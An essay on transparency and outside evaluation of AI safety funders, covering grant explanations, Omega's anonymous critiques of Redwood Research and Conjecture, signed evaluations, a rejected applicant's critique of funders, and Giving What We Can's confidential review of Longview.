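Another participant, Jason, suggested explaining a random tenth of grants, chosen after the funder had made its decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund had already published short explanations of some randomly chosen grants. Grilo guessed that detailed write-ups of a random tenth would be more than half as useful as write-ups of everything, and wanted larger grants to have a greater chance of selection. Jason worried that favoring larger grants would let grantmakers know in advance which decisions the public was likely to see. For Coefficient Giving, writing up a random tenth at 70 hours per grant would take slightly less than one person's working year. It would restore something like the spot checks Karnofsky had valued in 2014, although readers would not choose which grants to check.

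### Who benefits from an explanation

Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare, doubted that longer write-ups would do much good. He expected few people to read them, and thought most of those readers couldn't move much money or change what an organisation did. He said he would probably think them worthwhile if they could improve many people's donations, as GiveWell's do.

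Some readers told Karnofsky that they had already benefited a great deal from Open Philanthropy's published research. One said it had saved months of work, and others used its reports to start researching a new area or to learn about biological risks. Another reader compared the organisation to an academic whose reputation is secure. As funders become more expert, they have less to learn from the public, so those that consider only their own benefits will tend to publish less even as their knowledge becomes more useful to others.

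Karnofsky had considered these readers. He wrote in 2016 that helping others understand the "big picture" was the most important benefit of openness, and he thought a funder could achieve essentially all of it without explaining each grant. This is plausible for someone who wants to learn why AI might be dangerous or how a large funder chooses its causes, but much less so for a donor considering a particular research group. If an informed funder supported the group reluctantly or stopped supporting it, that donor needs to know why, which an essay on strategy won't explain.

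Bollard's doubts about the audience also apply less to AI safety than to animal welfare. If stock market listings make many AI company employees rich enough to become large donors, as Berger expects, more readers of a grant write-up will have money to give.

### Harm from publicity

Openness can hurt a grantee most easily in politics. An opponent who reads a funder's reasons for supporting a campaign may learn what the campaign will do next. Karnofsky also feared harassment, and thought readers could easily mistake work on AI risk for hostility to technology. Naik complained that Karnofsky kept mentioning such harms without giving examples. Karnofsky replied that public discussion had so far done Open Philanthropy little harm, and that he was trying to avoid risks.

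Bollard later gave an example from his own programme, which used to publish grantees' applications with their permission. In one, the Guardian proposed to produce content on factory farming, and the meat industry quoted the application as evidence that the newspaper was biased and only wanted the money. Publication also made applicants less frank. Some left things out, while others wrote a second application for the public, which took more of their time and still kept the candid version private.

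Publishing internal analyses can also embarrass a funder. A commenter called MathiasKB, who had read some of Open Philanthropy's analyses and thought they were pretty good, predicted to Grilo that if it published them all, someone would find factual errors, others would call the work irresponsible and demand a response, and the errors would soon appear in an essay about the incompetence of the community's leaders. MathiasKB wanted the analyses to be public, but thought people would first have to accept that reasonable work contains mistakes. Oliver Habryka, who had published rough evaluations of his own for the Long-Term Future Fund, recognised the pattern.

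Another commenter, cata, thought MathiasKB had too little faith in the truth. Critics had found fault with GiveWell's spreadsheets for years, and cata trusted GiveWell more because the spreadsheets were available to criticise. Silence can also damage a funder's reputation. Open Philanthropy paid for the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue, and people who knew the price argued about the grant before Open Philanthropy had published any of its reasons.

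These dangers vary widely between grants. Explaining a grant for lobbying could help the other side, but explaining a grant to a university laboratory that studies how language models work seldom would. A funder could publish its reasons by default and make exceptions, as Open Philanthropy roughly did before 2016. But its staff noticed that if almost every grant has a long explanation, a grant without one stands out, and people will guess that something is wrong. They therefore wanted to be able to skip some explanations without attracting attention.

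Random selection would largely solve this problem, because readers would assume that an unexplained grant hadn't been drawn. If a sensitive grant were drawn, the funder could quietly replace it. But the public would have to trust the funder not to replace embarrassing grants too, unless someone independent supervised the draw.

### What funders publish now

Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants had become very short by February 2024, when Grilo measured them. Grilo took the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas, including many outside AI. The grants averaged $14.2 million. Excluding standard text such as the grant investigator's name, 23 of the explanations were a single paragraph long. The other seven averaged about seven paragraphs, which brought the overall average to 2.5.

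Open Philanthropy's entries for its grants to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, contained little information. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood, worth $9.42 million in total, and in 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. Each entry was two sentences long and gave only the amount, the purpose (general support), and a description of Redwood as an organisation working on aligning advanced AI. The 2022 entry didn't cover what Redwood had achieved with the earlier money, what it planned to do next, or what doubts the grantmakers had, so an outsider who thought the grant was a mistake had no reasoning to respond to.

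From 2023, Open Philanthropy left most individual grantees' names off its grant pages, and it removed some names from older pages. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* still described a procedure in which communications staff drafted an account of each published grant and "why we made it", and the grant's investigator approved the text. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organisation produced summary pages for most grants until mid-2025 and now lists the vast majority in a database for each fund, usually within a few months. It sometimes groups similar grants in one entry. It withholds a few grants to protect grantees' safety or privacy, or because publicity would make the work much less effective.

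Coefficient Giving tells grantees something slightly different. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* states that the website will, by default, broadly outline the purpose of each grant and the reasons for it. Both statements can be true only if the database entries now provide what the old summaries did, and in either case grantees and readers should expect no more than an outline.

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) said that the organization's mission and values remained the same. Its written values have changed little. "Openness" in Coefficient Giving's *Operating Values* mostly means that staff give each other honest feedback, admit mistakes and consider unfamiliar ideas, and Open Philanthropy's *Operating Values* used the word in much the same way. Neither version includes a promise to explain grants to the public. Open Philanthropy's older mission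 statement went further, with a commitment to share its findings openly "so that anyone can build on our work".

Coefficient Giving still does part of what Karnofsky recommended. It publishes long posts about its AI strategy and has been frank about how quickly it now approves grants. But Karnofsky also said in 2016 that it would write in detail about many individual grants. His argument supports explaining fewer grants much more than it supports explaining almost none.

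Other funders vary widely:

| Funder | What the public can read about a grant |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A database entry for most grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The recipient, the amount and usually a few words on the purpose |
| Longview Philanthropy's private funds | Fund reports go to donors, not to the public |
| Transformative AI Fund | A database entry for public grants, with explanations of some grants in planned reports |
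| Manifund | The full application, with comments from the people deciding on it |

Longview offers access to its private funds mainly to donors who give more than $100,000. With its public fund closing, the information it shares will go mostly to people who were already better placed to get it.

EA Funds is trying a middle course with the Transformative AI Fund, which it calls "transparent by default". It plans quarterly reports with figures for the whole fund and explanations of representative grants, and promised the first one before the end of 2026. Explaining representative grants takes less work than explaining every grant, but the fund will choose which ones to include. Donors would learn more about its ordinary decisions from a random sample.

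Manifund keeps its workload down by having applicants do most of the writing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that it made 234 AI safety grants in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's public total, with one full-time employee. Its grants averaged about $26,000, far less than Coefficient Giving's. Austin Chen told Grilo that a public application contains about 70 per cent of the context a grantmaker has, and guessed that at least 80 per cent of applications in the effective altruism community would be suitable for publication. EA Funds had begun working on something similar in 2024, though Linch made no promises and thought publishing the rejected applications would be more useful than publishing the successful ones.

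Chen's estimate may be too optimistic for other funders, because people who apply to Manifund have already accepted publicity. Bollard's applicants became more guarded when they knew strangers would read their proposals. An application also presents only the applicant's side. The other 30 per cent probably includes references and a grantmaker's private doubts, which are what a donor most needs to know when deciding whether to back a project that someone else turned down.

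## The case for published outside criticism

Karnofsky may be right that a funder gets most of its useful criticism from people it already knows, but someone choosing between two job offers can't act on criticism that only the funder has heard. In 2023 an anonymous group called Omega began publishing critiques of prominent AI safety organisations so that newcomers could hear the criticism that circulated in private before deciding where to work.

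Publishing a criticism also gives the organisation it targets a chance to reply, which private warnings between funders don't. Even if the criticism is unfair, readers can compare it with the reply.

### Omega's method

Omega's main authors were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the effective altruism community. They chose organisations that received more than $10 million a year and had faced little outside evaluation. Such organisations attract many applicants and influence the rest of the field, and they can easily spare the staff time to reply. The authors left out OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because others had already criticised both at length.

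Omega's critiques drew on published research, interviews and news reports, as well as private conversations and its own observations. Omega compared each organisation's research with the best existing safety work and with the output of university laboratories. It thought that academic safety research wasn't always the most original, but that academia had strong standards of rigour. Omega sent drafts to the organisations before publication.

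### Redwood Research

The first critique, published in March 2023, was of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory founded in 2021. Redwood had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy, and about a third was for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several safety groups. Omega thought that Redwood had done some useful research, but too little for the money. Redwood had few senior machine-learning researchers and had changed direction several times. It also published little, much of it on a forum that researchers outside AI safety rarely read.

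A reader could check much of this. Conferences had accepted only two of Redwood's papers. Redwood's own staff had written in September 2022 that their first large project "fell well short" of its target. The project aimed to build a language model that would never write about someone getting hurt, even when people searched for inputs that would make it fail.

Omega also compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. Omega put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times CHAI's and didn't think Redwood's output was 3.5 times better. That ratio is too high. Omega seems to have counted Redwood's $10.7 million grant of 2022 as one year's funding, but the grant covered 18 months, or $7.1 million a year. A third of that went to Constellation, which left Redwood with about $4.8 million a year, or 1.6 times CHAI's funding.

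Omega acknowledged that the comparison looked better for Redwood by headcount, because only about half of CHAI's 24 researchers worked on extinction risks. Redwood was still expensive, partly because it paid fairly junior research engineers $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while academic researchers in the area earned around $40,000 to $50,000.

Other claims depended on people Omega didn't name, so readers couldn't test them. Some of Omega's reviewers had seen Redwood's unpublished research and thought it was generally weaker than the published work. Omega had also heard that many projects in a Redwood programme for junior researchers lacked proper supervision. The claim about unpublished research matters more, because good unpublished work would have made Redwood better value than it looked.

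Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, largely conceded the main point, agreeing that Redwood was producing too little research. He blamed this in substantial part on its structure and management. He said that Redwood expected most of its value to come from futures in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far. One reader noticed that he hadn't responded to the points about senior researchers and Redwood's ties to its main funder.

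The most detailed technical reply came from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood. Omega had called the failure of the first project "wholly unsurprising", since hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems. Steinhardt answered that anyone could say the same of any ambitious project that failed, and that people had advised against many of his most successful projects because they expected them to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had been too slow to see that its methods weren't working, and had made the task harder by pursuing two ambitious goals at once. Omega replied that it had not meant to criticise the choice of problem.

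Steinhardt also disagreed about Redwood's staff. He rated Buck Shlegeris, then its chief technology officer, as equal to a research scientist at a top university, despite Shlegeris's limited experience in machine learning. Some of Omega's contributors thought more highly of Shlegeris as a result.

Two other replies contained information that outsiders would have struggled to find. A member of ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that ARC Evals had found more staff through Redwood's training programmes and other community work than through any other source. Omega's comparison of research papers had missed this benefit. Steinhardt complained that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded some excellent academics. One of its grantmakers explained that nobody had rejected them. The grantmaker had been slow to contact them because he or she was busy with applicants who had lost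 money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

Karnofsky could fairly point out that the best replies came from people who already knew Redwood or its funder. But those people might never have written their replies down if Omega hadn't published first. Someone with no connections in Berkeley could now read a professor's argument with the critics, and learn that some unfunded academics were just waiting to be contacted.

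### Conjecture

Omega's second critique, of Conjecture in June 2023, was harsher. Conjecture was a for-profit company in London that had raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists, and had grown from 4 employees to at least 22. Omega judged that all its public research combined wouldn't meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than for a full conference paper. To Omega, the hypotheses were often unclear and the evidence seemed selective. Omega thought the company had expanded before it had promising results, which would make it harder to change course. It also doubted that Conjecture had a good plan to keep its investors' wish for profit from overriding safety.

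Readers could judge the research for themselves because Conjecture had posted it online, along with a retrospective in which it admitted several mistakes. The company's new programme, cognitive emulation, aimed to build AI systems that reason in human-like steps. The programme was harder to judge because Conjecture was withholding details that it feared could be dangerous.

Omega's hardest claim to check was that Conjecture had given investors a much more product-focused account of its plans than it gave to funders in the effective altruism community. Omega said this came from several sources it couldn't name, who had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders who had negotiated with investors. But a commenter called Marius had heard from current and former staff that the company had been direct with investors about wanting to reduce catastrophic risks. Omega accepted that Conjecture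 might have been more open with some investors than with others, but an outside reader had no way to tell who was right.

Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already admitted this in public. But they objected that the critique relied on outdated plans and on private conversations described too vaguely to answer. They believed most of the critique came from confidential discussions in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who recommended grants for the fund. Omega denied this, saying more than 90 per cent came from public information and the authors' own impressions, but removed two details.

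Both sides said they wanted more openness. Conjecture offered to debate anyone in public and suggested that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its plans. Omega said it didn't have time for a debate.

Omega advised most people not to work at Conjecture, and Marius objected that such public advice needs very strong evidence. Another commenter, Rohin, asked why advice against working somewhere should need more evidence than a recommendation. Someone can call an organisation a great place to work without giving any reasons, and nobody complains. Marius came to agree that both should meet the same standard, though he would still have worded the advice differently. If only criticism needs strong evidence, newcomers will hear far more praise than criticism.

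### How many failures to expect

Marius also thought Omega was judging Conjecture too early. The company was looking for rare successes, or "hits", and had posted preliminary findings that it never meant as conference papers. He argued that criticising such groups for weak early results would push researchers towards small, safe projects. Rohin replied that a funder can't support everyone who claims to be looking for hits, and that people who defend such a group should explain why they expect it to succeed.

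Omega answered the objection in its July 2023 introduction to the series by calculating that $10 million pays for 33 person-years of work, at a generous cost of $300,000 per employee per year. Omega thought this was more than enough to test several approaches, and that a lack of hits would be strong evidence of a mistake. It also expected good researchers to fail informatively, for example by producing rigorous negative results that saved others from the same dead end.

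The strength of the evidence depends on how rare successes are. Suppose a serious attempt at a new idea takes three person-years, so $10 million pays for 11 attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all 11 fail |
|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 9% |

A donor might initially think a group is equally likely to be good, with a 10 per cent chance of success at each attempt, or poor, with a 2 per cent chance. After 11 failures, the donor should think there is a 28 per cent chance that the group is good. Despite this substantial drop from 50 per cent, many donors would still fund the group if a success were valuable enough. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. If they all rest on one mistaken idea, the donor learns little more from 11 failures than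 from one, except that the group was slow to abandon the idea.

Conjecture hadn't yet done 33 person-years of research anyway. Its first research programme ran for about eight months in 2022, and Marius believed that only about eight people had worked on the published results. That is just over five person-years, or fewer than two attempts under the assumptions above. Even a good group would usually have nothing to show by then. Omega made a stronger argument when it said the company should have waited for results before hiring so many people.

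### What happened to the two organisations

Redwood has since worked mainly on AI control, which means designing safeguards that should hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, which shows that it now thinks very highly of the organisation. This doesn't prove Omega wrong about Redwood in 2023, when Redwood's chief executive agreed that output was too low. Omega had also said it was "cautiously optimistic" about Redwood's potential and noted that many successful organisations change course at that stage. But a job applicant who turned Redwood down because of the critique may have missed a good opportunity.

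The grant is also weak evidence against the critique, because Omega had questioned the funder's judgement of Redwood. Readers who want to form their own view can now also draw on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, in which Shlegeris and Greenblatt spent nearly four hours discussing their work and the organisation's past. Shlegeris was glad to have much of that history on public record.

Conjecture's record is more mixed. Omega had dismissed Conjecture's early research, which included a post on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. Marius said at the time that this work had led several independent researchers to change direction. He was right to take it seriously, because by the end of 2023 other groups, including Anthropic, had published prominent research using the technique, and it became one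 of the most common in the field. Researchers still disagree about how much it reveals.

Conjecture gained little from this, because it had already moved on to cognitive emulation and the post's lead author had left. Cognitive emulation hasn't caught on in the same way. So Omega seems to have underrated some of the early research, but its doubts about the company's strategy have held up better. A donor deciding whether to fund Conjecture in 2023 mainly needed to know about the strategy.

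### Anonymous critics

Omega said its writers would have preferred to sign their work but thought doing so would harm them professionally. AI safety is a small field, and critics may later need a job, a grant or a reference from the people they criticised. Omega told readers not to assume that its writers were unbiased or had nothing to gain, and the writers believed their criticisms could stand regardless of who made them.

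Anyone can count the papers Redwood had published, but readers can't check what unnamed sources said about negotiations with investors. To believe those claims, a reader must trust Omega to have chosen honest sources and reported them accurately, without knowing whether an author once worked for a competitor or had applied to Conjecture and been turned down. Anonymity can also hide the best evidence. Omega explained that its authors often couldn't say they had seen something themselves, because that might reveal who they were.

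A reply to the series on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people have a right to face their accusers. Its author complained that Omega had mixed facts with subjective judgements and gossip, and had urged an organisation to stop hiring until it dealt with anonymous complaints. The second complaint was slightly unfair, as Omega had suggested that Conjecture stop hiring junior staff until it found research directions worth expanding. But the author was right that someone acting in bad faith could write in much the same way. The author proposed a small panel of trusted people from different organisations to check an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and possible biases.

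This reply was also anonymous. One commenter thought that if people needed a disposable account even to criticise an anonymous critic, they must be more afraid than the commenter had realised. The reply's author saw no inconsistency, and offered to go through a check of this kind if someone set one up.

A panel would help readers judge the critic's interests, but it couldn't tell them whether a particular accusation was true unless it also spoke to the sources. Critics would also have to trust its members with their names, which is risky in a field where most people know each other. Anonymous authors could more easily improve their criticism by separating the claims that readers can check from those they must take on trust. Omega did something like this by keeping most of its factual background apart from its criticisms, but the criticisms still mixed both kinds of claim.

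Oliver Habryka's response suggests that Omega was right about how much criticism stays private. He disagreed strongly with both critiques, but said he had been considering a post on his own substantial concerns about Conjecture. He offered to help with future critiques because, after FTX collapsed, he wanted more people to examine organisations in the field.

Omega never published the critique of Anthropic that it had promised. Its account has no posts after its July 2023 introduction and no explanation of why they stopped. The authors had said they were taking a short break. One wrote that the reaction to the Conjecture critique had made for a hard few days, and that people might have phrased their comments differently if the authors hadn't been anonymous.

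The work was also slow and unpaid. Omega estimated that the Redwood critique took at least 50 hours to write. At $200 an hour, that would have cost $10,000, or about 0.05% of the money Redwood had received. Donors and job applicants could all benefit from such a critique, but none of them had much reason to pay for it alone. Because the critics were anonymous, they couldn't gain a reputation from it either.

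### Evaluations under the author's own name

Sempere (2021) tried a milder and more systematic form of outside criticism in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, two years before Omega. He wanted to find out whether he could estimate the impact of longtermist organisations numerically, as GiveWell does for global health charities. For each organisation, he listed the questions an estimate would have to answer and gave tentative answers to some of them.

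He didn't get as far as a ranking. He would have had to put a number on every remaining uncertainty and then convert the results to a common unit, so that, for example, lobbying in the British parliament could be compared with philosophy at Oxford. One candidate was the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future, but nobody knows how to measure it. Another was a quality-adjusted research project, which would be easier to count, but projects of equal quality in different fields may do very different amounts of good.

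Sempere sometimes couldn't obtain even simple facts. He asked the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, about its budget and staff, and got no answer. Several organisations listed affiliates who might be working part-time or mainly employed elsewhere, so he couldn't easily tell how many people each budget supported. The Center on Long-Term Risk was an exception, with a published budget of $1.83 million for the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff.

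ALLFED published a model of its own impact, which gave a roughly 95 per cent chance that extra money for its work would do more good than extra money for AI safety. When Sempere replaced some of the model's assumptions with his own, the estimate fell to about 50 per cent. He still thought the case for such work was fairly solid, but trusted the original figure less. He needed no inside knowledge to make this correction, which is the kind that GiveWell's spreadsheets also allow.

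Where an organisation had published less, he often had to rely on other people's opinions. He found the Future of Humanity Institute too large to evaluate quickly, and it had no annual review to start from, so he relied on its status. Omega later warned newcomers against judging organisations by their prominence, but even an experienced outsider did so when he lacked better evidence. For the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, he wondered how far to defer to Open Philanthropy, which probably knew things that he didn't.

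Sempere was unusually frank about his own mistakes. By his count, his earlier review of 24 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund contained two significant errors and about six minor ones, and his review of ten prize-winning posts had significant errors in at least three cases. He warned readers not to base real decisions on the new evaluations in their current form. Readers can use these error rates to decide how much weight to give him. They could not do this with Omega because it had no public record before its first critique.

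Sempere's work was signed but still subjective. He sorted researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by whether he found their work valuable, and put about 14 of roughly 23 in the least favourable group. Readers of a draft called this "almost unfairly subjective". He included their comment and labelled the section as his personal view.

### A rejected applicant's critique of the funders

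Omega had planned to criticise Open Philanthropy as well, but no such post appeared. In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a seven-part series about AI safety funders on the Effective Altruism Forum. Five of them had each turned down an application for money from the group: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview and the smaller Macroscopic Ventures. By the end of the series, the group could no longer pay any staff.

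The director argued that the funders supported too much research on AI policy and too little advocacy, because few of their staff had ever worked in politics. He used public biographies to count the advocacy experts among the people involved in grantmaking at the five organisations. Someone with several years' experience of advocacy counted as one expert, a borderline case as half, and someone with about a year's experience as 0.15. He found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience, for a total of 5. A similar method gave 19 researchers, nearly four for every advocacy expert.

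The weights are arbitrary, but even if each borderline case counted fully as an advocacy expert and not at all as a researcher, researchers would still outnumber advocates by more than two to one. The imbalance doesn't show that the funders' decisions were wrong. They might have hired researchers because they already believed, for good reasons, that research was more useful. They had also begun to hire people with more policy experience, as the director acknowledged.

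He also complained that the funders had no written scoring rubrics. He had spent five years running grant competitions for services for homeless people, in which applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result. A housing programme might get up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. A funder could overrule the total, but would have to explain why. He thought this would make grantmakers less likely to favour whatever felt familiar.

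He published the rejection emails from Open Philanthropy and Longview in full, so readers could see how little they explained. Longview wrote only that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Open Philanthropy admired the group's ideas on policy, but wasn't convinced by its record of lobbying and thought it fell short of an "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations. It gave no scores and didn't say where the bar was. Its published criteria included track record and strategic judgement, but it applied them "holistically".

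The director sent drafts of his last two posts to all five funders. Some corrected factual errors, but he thought none had answered his main points. One grantmaker replied that applicants would try to game explicit targets. If a funder gave points for meetings with congressional staff, advocates might arrange hundreds of pointless ones. The director proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and the director responded with examples of foundations that publish scoring rubrics. Another grantmaker said cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.

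Habryka replied that the Long-Term Future Fund had struggled for years to hire enough grantmakers. The director suggested paying more and recruiting from ordinary foundations, where people know how to assess budgets and performance targets. He would leave technical questions to part-time advisers. Another grantmaker warned that public complaints like the director's would make it even harder to recruit people with political experience.

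A rubric works well for housing because a funder can count apartments and later check whether people live in them. The director himself argued that AI policy gives funders almost no such feedback, since the world either suffers a catastrophe or doesn't. When a reader objected that funders could measure the progress of advocacy in much more detail, he agreed he had overstated this and suggested counting edits to bills and favourable press mentions. But a funder would still have to guess how much an edit to a bill reduces the risk of catastrophe. With a rubric, the funder would state that guess openly and apply it consistently to every applicant, though the guess could still be wrong.

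When two groups of recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund value the same project eighty times differently, scores for each criterion would show where they disagree. An applicant who knew the criteria could also decide not to apply, or not to start the organisation. The director said that if he had known in 2023 what the funders expected, he might have turned the work down, which would have saved the funders about $2 million. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could pay to design good rubrics with about half a per cent of what it spent on AI policy grants.

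The director had an interest in the dispute, but he signed his work, so readers knew what that interest was. They could discount his opinion of his own organisation and still count the grantmakers' political jobs themselves. He also knew more about the rejections than any disinterested critic could have, because the funders had sent him the emails.

Coefficient Giving has since shortened its approval process, so it seems to have taken the opposite view of how much procedure a grant needs. The field may also train its grantmakers more systematically. Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, mentioned a course then in preparation on the fundamentals of AI safety grantmaking, and was recruiting grantmakers to help write the curriculum. If they all come from the funds that the director criticised, new grantmakers will learn the methods he objected to.

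## The case for confidential review by a third party

Omega and its critics never settled what Conjecture had told its investors, because the people who knew wouldn't speak publicly. A reviewer trusted by both sides could have read the investor documents in private and published a short answer. Financial auditors similarly examine a company's private accounts and publish an opinion, which shareholders rely on without seeing the records.

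In a confidential review, an organisation shows private material to an outsider on agreed terms, and the outsider publishes conclusions but not all the evidence. This protects grantees' privacy and companies' trade secrets. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the organisation.

### How much a good verdict proves

A reviewer chosen by the organisation may hope to be chosen again, and one who saw only hand-picked documents may have missed the worst ones. Readers also need to know who paid for the review, who could cut passages from it, and whether the reviewer could have published an unfavourable verdict.

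Suppose 70 of every 100 organisations are sound, and a reviewer passes 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. An organisation that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being sound, and one that fails has a 23 per cent chance.

If organisations can block bad verdicts, one with a published pass still has a 91 per cent chance of being sound, because the reviewer reaches that verdict in the same way. But readers can no longer tell organisations that failed from those that nobody reviewed. If the reviewer examines half of all organisations, one with no published verdict has a 59 per cent chance of being sound, so an unsound organisation gains a lot by blocking a bad verdict.

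Pressure on the reviewer also makes favourable verdicts less reliable. If a reviewer who wants to be invited back passes half of the organisations that would otherwise have failed, an organisation that passes has only a 79 per cent chance of being sound.

### What Giving What We Can saw at Longview

In November 2023 Giving What We Can published a review of Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. It was not a neutral reviewer, since it had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants and written the fund's publicity. It stopped doing the publicity work partway through the evaluation. Townsend (2023) disclosed all of this in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, and also disclosed that Giving What We Can and the fund were projects of the same legal entity.

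Longview let the evaluators read its internal grantmaking guide, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its advisers. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations from across Longview's work. For several of the fund's own grants, they saw nearly all of the internal case for funding, but for the rest they saw only what Longview had told donors.

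Townsend doesn't say the grants were chosen at random. The fund wasn't set up for outside evaluation, so the evaluators could see only a limited number of past grants, and Longview had anonymised sensitive points in some of them. Even if a quarter of Longview's grants were badly reasoned, a random sample of six would include none of those 18 per cent of the time. The evaluators also saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so they learned little about how well it decides what to reject.

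The evaluators examined one of the fund's technical grants in some depth. Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and the project's previous funder. The evaluators looked for gaps in the reasoning and found no significant ones, but they didn't know the field and had to accept most of the key premises from Longview and its advisers. A donor who relied on the evaluators' verdict was therefore still relying indirectly on Longview's advisers.

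The evaluators could check more of an older grant because they knew the grantee. Longview had made forecasts about the project, and public information showed that the grantee had met or exceeded them. The evaluators also noticed that Longview's notes on the people involved contained nothing negative. Longview told them it generally checked its forecasts only when considering whether to renew a grant.

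Townsend concluded that Longview had solid processes and that its grants were plausibly highly cost-effective. Giving What We Can gave Longview's fund its "top-rated" label and planned to send it half the budget of the new Risks and Resilience Fund, though Townsend did not give a dollar amount. The verdict could also affect other people's donations. Before the review, Giving What We Can had asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they might start relying on if it reviewed those evaluators and was satisfied. Six named Longview.

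Longview's internal papers nearly always discussed the case against a grant, but the fund's public reports left it out. This finding was awkward for the reviewer, Giving What We Can, which had written those reports. Nobody could have discovered the omission without seeing both sets of documents.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and the shelf life of a verdict

The other half of the budget was to go to the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* credits the fund with strong applicants and a good basic process, but faults its managers for recording too little of their reasoning and answering applicants too slowly. Townsend thought Longview's processes needed less improvement, but didn't conclude that its grants were better. A donation to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for something nobody else would fund, while a donation to Longview's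 fund might replace money from one of Longview's wealthy clients.

The evaluators found no clear reason to prefer either fund, but they spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. The equal split therefore reflects their uncertainty rather than a finding that the two funds were equally good.

Both funds are closed or closing, so neither recommendation is much use to a donor today. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* counts one thing in favour of the Transformative AI Fund: the Long-Term Future Fund's managers passed on roughly $1 million that they could have granted themselves. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, when there will be grants to examine, so people who give before then will have no review to guide them.

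Giving What We Can has shown that it is willing to publish negative verdicts, at least in other causes. In 2023 it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, and it abandoned a review of the Happier Lives Institute and published an explanation. Animal Charity Evaluators (2024) was disappointed when Giving What We Can reached the same decision about it a year later, and suspected that the reviewers had judged its published reports more than its internal decisions. The research director of Founders Pledge, whose global health fund was also turned down in 2024, complained that the reviewers had seen its internal reasoning but given too little weight to the parts without numbers.

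These disputes make the favourable verdicts more credible, because readers know that organisations can fail a review. The reviews can also lead to improvements. Animal Charity Evaluators changed its grants programme after the 2023 review, and Giving What We Can recommended the programme in 2024.

### Why there are so few evaluators

When Eevee asked *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), several commenters blamed the lack of customers. GiveWell serves many small donors, whereas a few large funders supplied most of the money for longtermist work. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher who had worked on evaluation, hadn't seen much interest in paying for it. Joel Becker had taken early steps towards an evaluator and found that funders' lack of interest held it back. But Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he would love to fund an evaluator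 if the people running it were good enough.

Finding those people is hard. Gooen thought that many of the strongest candidates preferred to work for Open Philanthropy or do safety work themselves. Giving What We Can's own evaluators admitted that they lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks. Larks, a forum writer, publicly reviewed AI safety organisations for years but stopped because the job had become huge and somewhat painful. Larks rarely knew whether the reviews helped anyone, and some donors took years to mention that they had used them.

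Friendship also discourages frank evaluation. Gooen observed that people in the field were mostly on good terms and that candid assessments were missing. Emre Kaplan argued, more cynically, that evaluators exist to challenge how a field spends its money, and that effective altruists felt little need to disrupt a field they already ran.

Nobody can observe a reduction in extinction risk, so even a willing and expert evaluator must decide what to measure. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, suggested testing a project's earlier steps, such as whether a method finds known viruses in genetic data. Another participant, CEvans, accepted this for a narrow field but pointed out that comparing such a project with others still takes a long chain of guesses.

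Larsen thought rough numbers were better than none and offered two examples, measured in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of an AI catastrophe. A campaign for a law on training powerful models might have a 4 per cent chance of success, and the law might reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, an expected reduction of 400 microdooms. Larsen estimated a year's work by an average participant in a research training programme at about 1.6 microdooms.

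Larsen called both estimates terrible and said a badly designed law might have an effect of −5 per cent instead of +1 per cent. That change alone would turn the campaign's 400 microdooms into −2,000. An evaluator who published such figures would at least show readers which guess affected the total most, but CEvans feared that donors who didn't know the field would take the totals too seriously.

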